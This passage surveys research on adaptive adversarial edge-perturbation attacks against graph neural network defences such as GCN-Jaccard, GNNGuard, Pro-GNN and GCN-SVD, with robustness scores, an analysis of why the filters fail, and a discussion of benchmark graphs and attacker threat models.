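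Suppose a model has 86% accuracy on the clean graph, a model without edges has 70%, and the attack lowers the first model's accuracy linearly to 70% at a budget of 8%. The area is ½ × 16 × 8 = 64. If the scale runs to a budget of 15%, perfect accuracy would give an area of 30 × 15 = 450, so the score is 64/450, or 0.14. If the attack did no harm, the score would be 16/30, or 0.53.

For targeted attacks, they used the whole area under the curve. These attacks misled the models on nearly every target within the maximum budget, so the area mainly measures how much of that budget the attacks needed.

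### GCN-SVD collapses and the others lose their advantage

On average, scores were 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under transfer attacks, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons. The transfer attacks were already stronger than usual, because Mujkanovic and colleagues had again used the strongest of several attacks in the global setting.

The next table shows RAUC on Cora ML for two kinds of global attack. In the columns marked "GCN's", the attacker designed the changes for the undefended GCN. In those marked "own", the attacker designed them for the model in that row.

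| Model | Poisoning, GCN's | Poisoning, own | Evasion, GCN's | Evasion, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Under an attack designed for the GCN, all four defences look more robust than the GCN, and GNNGuard scores about twice as high. When each model faces an attack designed for it, none of the four does better than the GCN. GNNGuard's score falls by more than 60% in both settings.

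The edge changes prepared for Pro-GNN also lowered the plain GCN's score to 0.10. GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN and the GCN therefore have the same score under the strongest poisoning attack found for each, so the small differences under poisoning do not prove that the three defences are worse than no defence. Under evasion, however, GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard were less robust than the GCN.

GCN-SVD did much worse than the rest. Its test accuracy fell to 24% when the attacker changed 2.5% of the edges before training, and to 9% when the attacker changed 5% after training. The 9% is below the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven equally common classes, so that attack steered most nodes into wrong classes as well as removing the useful information in the graph.

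Almost half of the seven defences did worse than the GCN under global attack, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage over the GCN in certain settings. The largest advantage in this test was under evasion on Cora ML, where Soft-Median-GDC scored 0.29 under the attack designed against it. The ranking also changed between graphs, as GRAND did well on Citeseer but was less convincing on Cora ML.

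Mujkanovic and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on clean graphs also had higher robustness scores, and concluded that robustness to edge changes does not require lower accuracy. Part of this pattern arises because the score is the area under a curve that starts at the clean accuracy, so higher clean accuracy tends to raise the score.

All these scores are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack could lower them. Many researchers have worked on attacks against the GCN, while each defence faced an attack that one team had recently designed. The defences' scores therefore probably overstate robustness more than the GCN's score does, which biases the comparison in the defences' favour.

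The study also includes a small test, run with a single random seed, on ogbn-arXiv, a graph with about 170,000 nodes. The defence, a version of GCN-Jaccard that uses cosine similarity, gave some protection against a transfer attack but did slightly worse than the GCN against an adaptive one.

The attacks changed only edges. GCN-SVD also truncates the feature matrix, but in preliminary tests Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this gave little protection against feature changes, even when the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

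### How the attacks get past each filter

The edge changes that worked best against each model show what its filter misses. The table gives averages for the strongest global attacks. The first three numeric columns describe the pairs of nodes that the attacker linked or unlinked.

| Model attacked | Average degree | Share with the same class | Jaccard similarity | Share of changes that were deletions |
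|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.028 | 0.1% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 2.1 | 2.4% | 0.037 | 0.1% |
| GNNGuard | 3.2 | 6.8% | 0.095 | 1.2% |
| Pro-GNN | 2.0 | 4.3% | 0.032 | 0.6% |
| GCN-SVD | 19.9 | 6.1% | 0.025 | 0.1% |

**GCN-Jaccard.** The attack hardly had to change. About 98% of the pairs still belonged to different classes, and their average similarity was only slightly higher than in the attack on the GCN. With a threshold of 0, one shared word is enough to keep an edge. Two papers with 18 vocabulary words each and one word in common have a Jaccard similarity of 1/35, or about 0.03. Cora ML contains many such pairs from different subjects, so the attacker can still add plenty of harmful edges that pass the filter.

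The attack on GCN-SVD connected nodes with an average degree of about 20, compared with 2 in the attack on the GCN. Nodes with many links tend to dominate the leading singular vectors, so truncation keeps more of a false edge between them, while it removes much of the real structure around nodes with fewer links. The surviving false edges probably make up a large share of the rebuilt graph, which would explain why GCN-SVD did so much worse than the GCN.

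These attacks also disturbed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on the GCN did. A limited number of real edge changes can therefore disturb the large singular values, which LowBlow did only with fractional changes. Some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed the large singular values, which undermines the original reason for discarding the small ones.

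One part of Entezari and colleagues' reply remains untested, because nobody in this exchange reports the accuracy of GCN-SVD under an adaptive attack that also passes the degree test. The reported adaptive attacks did not have to preserve the degree distribution, and adding edges at well-connected nodes could well change it. The finding that this restriction barely weakens an attack comes from tests of Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann designed against undefended networks.

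**GNNGuard.** This filter caused the largest change in the similarity of the pairs the attacker chose, raising it to more than three times its value in the attack on the GCN. Even so, 93% of the pairs joined nodes of different classes. Once such an edge passes the cut-off, the released code gives it almost as much weight as a genuine one.

Edge deletions also made up a larger share of the changes in targeted attacks on GNNGuard (14%) than in those on the GCN (2%). GNNGuard can lower the weight of an existing edge but cannot restore a missing one. It also removes some genuine edges, so a node may already have few useful neighbours when the attacker deletes another edge.

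**Pro-GNN** was harder to attack because it combines several objectives and learns the graph during training. At first, the poisoning attack worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues overcame this by preparing the attack on several networks with different seeds. Under evasion, Pro-GNN was still only as robust as the GCN. Its learned graph must stay close to the observed one, so false edges that do not conflict strongly with its other objectives can remain.

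### When a failed attack makes a defence look strong

Most adaptive attacks use gradients to estimate how much each possible edge change would raise the model's error, then make the changes with the largest estimated effect. If these estimates are wrong, the attacker wastes its limited number of changes, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

Gradients give unreliable estimates of how much an added edge will harm GCN-SVD, because a small change to a graph can sharply rotate its singular vectors. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas adding an edge changes an entry in the adjacency matrix from 0 to 1. The edge with the largest gradient may therefore do little harm.

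Hard cut-offs cause the opposite problem, because the gradient is zero for any edge well below the threshold. A slight change in such an edge's weight has no effect on the output, so the attacker can't use the gradient to learn what the edge would do if it got through. GNNGuard's released code also leaves the similarities out of the gradient calculation. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced or switched off such steps while searching for edge changes, but tested the resulting graphs on the complete defence.

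Image researchers had met this problem earlier. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and broke seven, which had in effect relied on misleading gradients. Graph researchers were slow to apply the lesson. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that papers often listed PGD as the attack but omitted the model it was computed on, and that this model was almost always an undefended GCN.

A tester can check whether an adaptive attack has worked properly:

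- **Compare it with transfer attacks.** The adaptive attacker could have chosen the same edges as any transfer attack. If a transfer attack does more damage, the adaptive search has missed something.
- **Try a search without gradients.** For a targeted attack, a program can test every possible change near the target and keep the most harmful one at each step. This simple method was the strongest targeted attack on most of the models in the study.
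- **Check what the attack tries to maximise.** The usual training loss keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in answers that are already wrong. A global attack that uses it can spend its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies.
- **Vary the attack's settings.** Metattack became weaker when it trained its substitute model with Adam, a popular optimisation method, than when it used plain gradient descent.

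An attack tailored to a defence need not take long to develop. The first successful one took about half an hour for GCN-Jaccard and three days for GCN-SVD. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it.

### A ready-made set of attacked graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the graphs their attacks produced, so that others can test a new defence without first designing an attack. If the defence loses its advantage over the GCN on any of these graphs, it is not robust in the worst case.

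The set is still in use. *GPromptShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for graph models that users adapt with learned prompts, describes it as a minimum standard for adaptive robustness. The set contains about 2,700 graphs and covers Citeseer and Cora-ML, with five data splits, both poisoning and evasion, and budgets from 0 to 15% of the edges.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, as GCN-SVD illustrates. Suppose GCN-SVD had been invented after the set appeared, so that none of the set's graphs were designed against it. The table shows GCN-SVD's lowest score on the Cora ML graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues prepared for the other models, the GCN's lowest score on any graph, and GCN-SVD's score under the attack designed against it.

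| Setting | GCN, lowest score | GCN-SVD, graphs for other models | GCN-SVD, its own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Evasion | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

GCN-SVD would have looked slightly more robust than the GCN in both settings. The edge changes that break GCN-SVD are so unusual that they barely affect other models. The GCN still scored 0.51 on those graphs, close to its expected score without an attack. A set of perturbed graphs can therefore expose only weaknesses that a new defence shares with the models attacked to produce the set. Both source graphs are small, homophilous citation networks, so passing is weak evidence of robustness on other kinds of data.

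### Choosing which nodes to label

A defender can also make a network more robust by choosing which nodes to label for training, without changing the graph or the model. Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2024) studied this choice in *Complex network effects on the robustness of graph convolutional networks*. They reasoned that a GCN classifies a node correctly more often when several of its neighbours have labels.

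The experiments compared three ways of choosing which 10% of the nodes to label: random selection, StratDegree and GreedyCover. StratDegree picks the nodes with the most links in each class. GreedyCover adds nodes to the training set one by one, always choosing the node with the most neighbours that still have few labelled neighbours themselves.

Miller and colleagues measured how many edge changes a targeted attack needed to reach a given success rate. Their methods often raised this number by a factor of two to four. The benefit was greater for influence attacks than for direct ones, where one or two changes were often enough. On Pubmed, random selection worked best. Labelling more nodes at random did not reliably have the same effect, so the choice of nodes seems to matter as well as their number.

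Miller and colleagues then used Mujkanovic and colleagues' published demonstration to run an adaptive global poisoning attack on a GCN, GCN-SVD and GNNGuard, with Citeseer and Cora as the datasets. The attack worked against both defences, but all three models kept higher accuracy when GreedyCover chose the training nodes. The text gives no figures for this gain.

They suggest that choosing which nodes to label should avoid the weaknesses of earlier defences because it does not alter the model. This needs further testing, because in their experiments they chose the nodes before the attack, using the clean graph. An attacker who had already changed the graph could influence which nodes GreedyCover picks. The method also requires a defender who can decide which nodes to label. In simulations, its benefit shrank as homophily fell and as the features became better predictors of the class.

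### Adaptive tests since 2025

Some newer papers include adaptive tests. Lee and Park tested their purifier this way in 2025, and Xue and colleagues did the same for ProGAP in 2026. The details of these tests matter because "adaptive" can describe very different attacks.

*RGDM* (2026) proposes a model that generates additional graph structure before another defence, SG-GSR, trains on the result. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows about this extra step and runs Metattack on the final, augmented graph, instead of on the original graph as in the usual test, changing 25% of the edges. Adding RGDM still improved SG-GSR's accuracy by a statistically significant amount on every dataset.

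This attacker acts once the augmentation can no longer repair the damage, but it still uses Metattack to choose which edges to change. A stricter test would search for changes that exploit how SG-GSR evaluates edges. The paper acknowledges this limit and says its results do not certify robustness against every attacker with full knowledge.

*PEANUT* (2026) introduces an attack that aligns its changes with the graph's eigenvectors and tests it against both basic filters on Cora. Jaccard filtering removed far more of the added changes than truncation did at rank 20 or rank 200. This fits the explanation for GCN-SVD's failure, since truncation should preserve changes that resemble the leading components. A Jaccard threshold of 0.05 protected better than 0.01, but it also deleted many genuine edges and lowered accuracy on the clean graph. The comparison does not show that GCN-Jaccard is safe,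 because the attack does not appear to have been designed to avoid dissimilar pairs.

### How much a real attacker would know

Some researchers consider an attacker with full knowledge unrealistic. Ngo and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark for what they call a practical setting, in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. They include an adaptive version of PRBCD but leave out attacks built to defeat a particular defence.

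Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and data, and that transfer attacks therefore remain relevant to security. They still support adaptive tests, arguing that a defence that survives the strongest attacker should leave fewer openings for a weaker one. A claim of general robustness also covers attackers who know the defence, so transfer attacks alone cannot support that claim.

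Some of the information that makes up full knowledge of a defence is harder to get than the rest. The trained weights and random seed may be secret, but the filtering rules of GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard are public, as are their usual thresholds. Even an attacker who only suspects that the defender deletes edges between dissimilar nodes can avoid adding such edges.

An attacker can sometimes do well without knowing which defence is in use. In published tests of poisoning on Cora ML, GNNGuard scored 0.26 against changes prepared for the GCN, 0.15 against changes prepared for Pro-GNN, and 0.10 against changes designed for GNNGuard itself. The corresponding scores for GCN-Jaccard were 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10. Changes prepared for Pro-GNN had no such advantage under evasion. Keeping the defence secret may therefore help less against poisoning than a test with GCN-based attacks would suggest.

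*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) raises a separate objection, that many attacks assume the attacker can rewrite any edge, which a real adversary may not be able to do. How much robustness matters therefore depends on the application. On a social network, for example, someone who runs fake accounts can create links from those accounts but cannot delete a friendship between two strangers. In an adaptive test, a defender can restrict which edges the attacker may change while still assuming that the attacker knows the filter.
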